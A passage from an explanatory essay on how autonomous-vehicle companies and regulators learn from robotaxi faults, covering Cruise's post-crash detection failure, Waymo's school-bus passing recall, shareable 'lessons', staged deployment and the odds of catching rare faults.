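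Most of the evidence for such duties comes from what happened without them. In Europe, the UN regulation will add reporting by manufacturers on vehicles in service, but it is not yet in force, so nobody can measure its effect. In the United States, crash reports and recalls have led to investigations, explanations and software changes, but neither robotaxi case shows how many injuries the reports and recalls prevented.

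### Corrections that other companies can use

The fault in Cruise's collision detector was specific to Cruise, but every robotaxi company needs to know that after a crash, a car should establish where a person is before it moves. A framework could require companies to publish corrected requirements like this one without revealing their code.

Krentsel and colleagues propose a suitable form for keeping them. Their "lesson" links a type of failure to a repair, and records the diagnosis, the evidence, the conditions where it applies, the person responsible for it and tests of whether it still works. Without the conditions, a lesson can be applied where it does harm. For example, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus on an undivided street like the one in Austin, but many American states exempt drivers on the far side of a divided highway, where a car that stopped anyway might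 cause a collision.

The collection also needs maintenance. Krentsel and colleagues point to the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades, whose rules became inconsistent and expensive to maintain even though experts had written them. AI agents could propose new lessons faster than people can check them. Companies may also hesitate to publish mistakes that competitors and lawyers for injured people will read. The law requires companies to file recall reports despite this reluctance, which is a reason to expand those reports instead of relying on voluntary ones.

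### Who bears the cost of learning

Companies that learn this way do so partly by risking harm to people who never agreed to take part, such as a child at a bus stop, and improving the next software release does not help those already harmed.

Staged deployment is the usual answer. Some mistakes will appear only in use, but a company can at least limit how many people they reach. Krentsel and colleagues describe a sequence for software:

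- replaying past data and running simulations
- "shadow" operation, in which the new version processes real inputs but its decisions have no effect
- release to a small group
- gradual release to everyone, with automatic checks and a way to go back.

This suits many AI agents, because a company can restrict an agent to actions that it can undo until a person approves the rest. Nobody can undo a collision, but shadow operation avoids that problem on the road. It would have suited the school-bus fault, because a human driver would have waited behind the bus while engineers recorded the software's decision to go. But it can't show how other people react to a car that behaves differently from the human driver, which is where some assumptions fail.

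Small stages are also poor at finding rare faults. If a fault causes a crash once every N miles on average, the chance of at least one such crash in a stage of n miles is roughly

**P = 1 − e^(−n/N)**

For a stage of one million miles, Cruise's estimate gives about a 10% chance of seeing the fault if N is 10 million, and 1% if N is 100 million. To have a 95% chance, the fleet would need to drive about 30 million or 300 million miles. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in July 2025, according to School Transportation News. Even at that rate, driving those distances would take 15 weeks or nearly three years, and by then the vehicles would no longer be in a small trial.

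The bus passes were far more frequent, but a partial release did not expose them either. Waymo released the faulty software on 20 August and deployed it broadly in mid-September, and the first event it knows of came on 22 September. Either the early stage included too few school buses, or nobody noticed the passes. A staged release can catch a fault early only if the first stages include conditions that could reveal it and somebody is watching for it.

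Staged deployment can therefore reduce the harm from common faults much more than the harm from rare ones. It also lets a company scale back service once a fault appears, if someone is willing to order it. In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service.

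A year later, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country while it worked on a remedy. Unlike the school district, which could only ask, California's regulator could take the cars off those roads before a remedy was ready.
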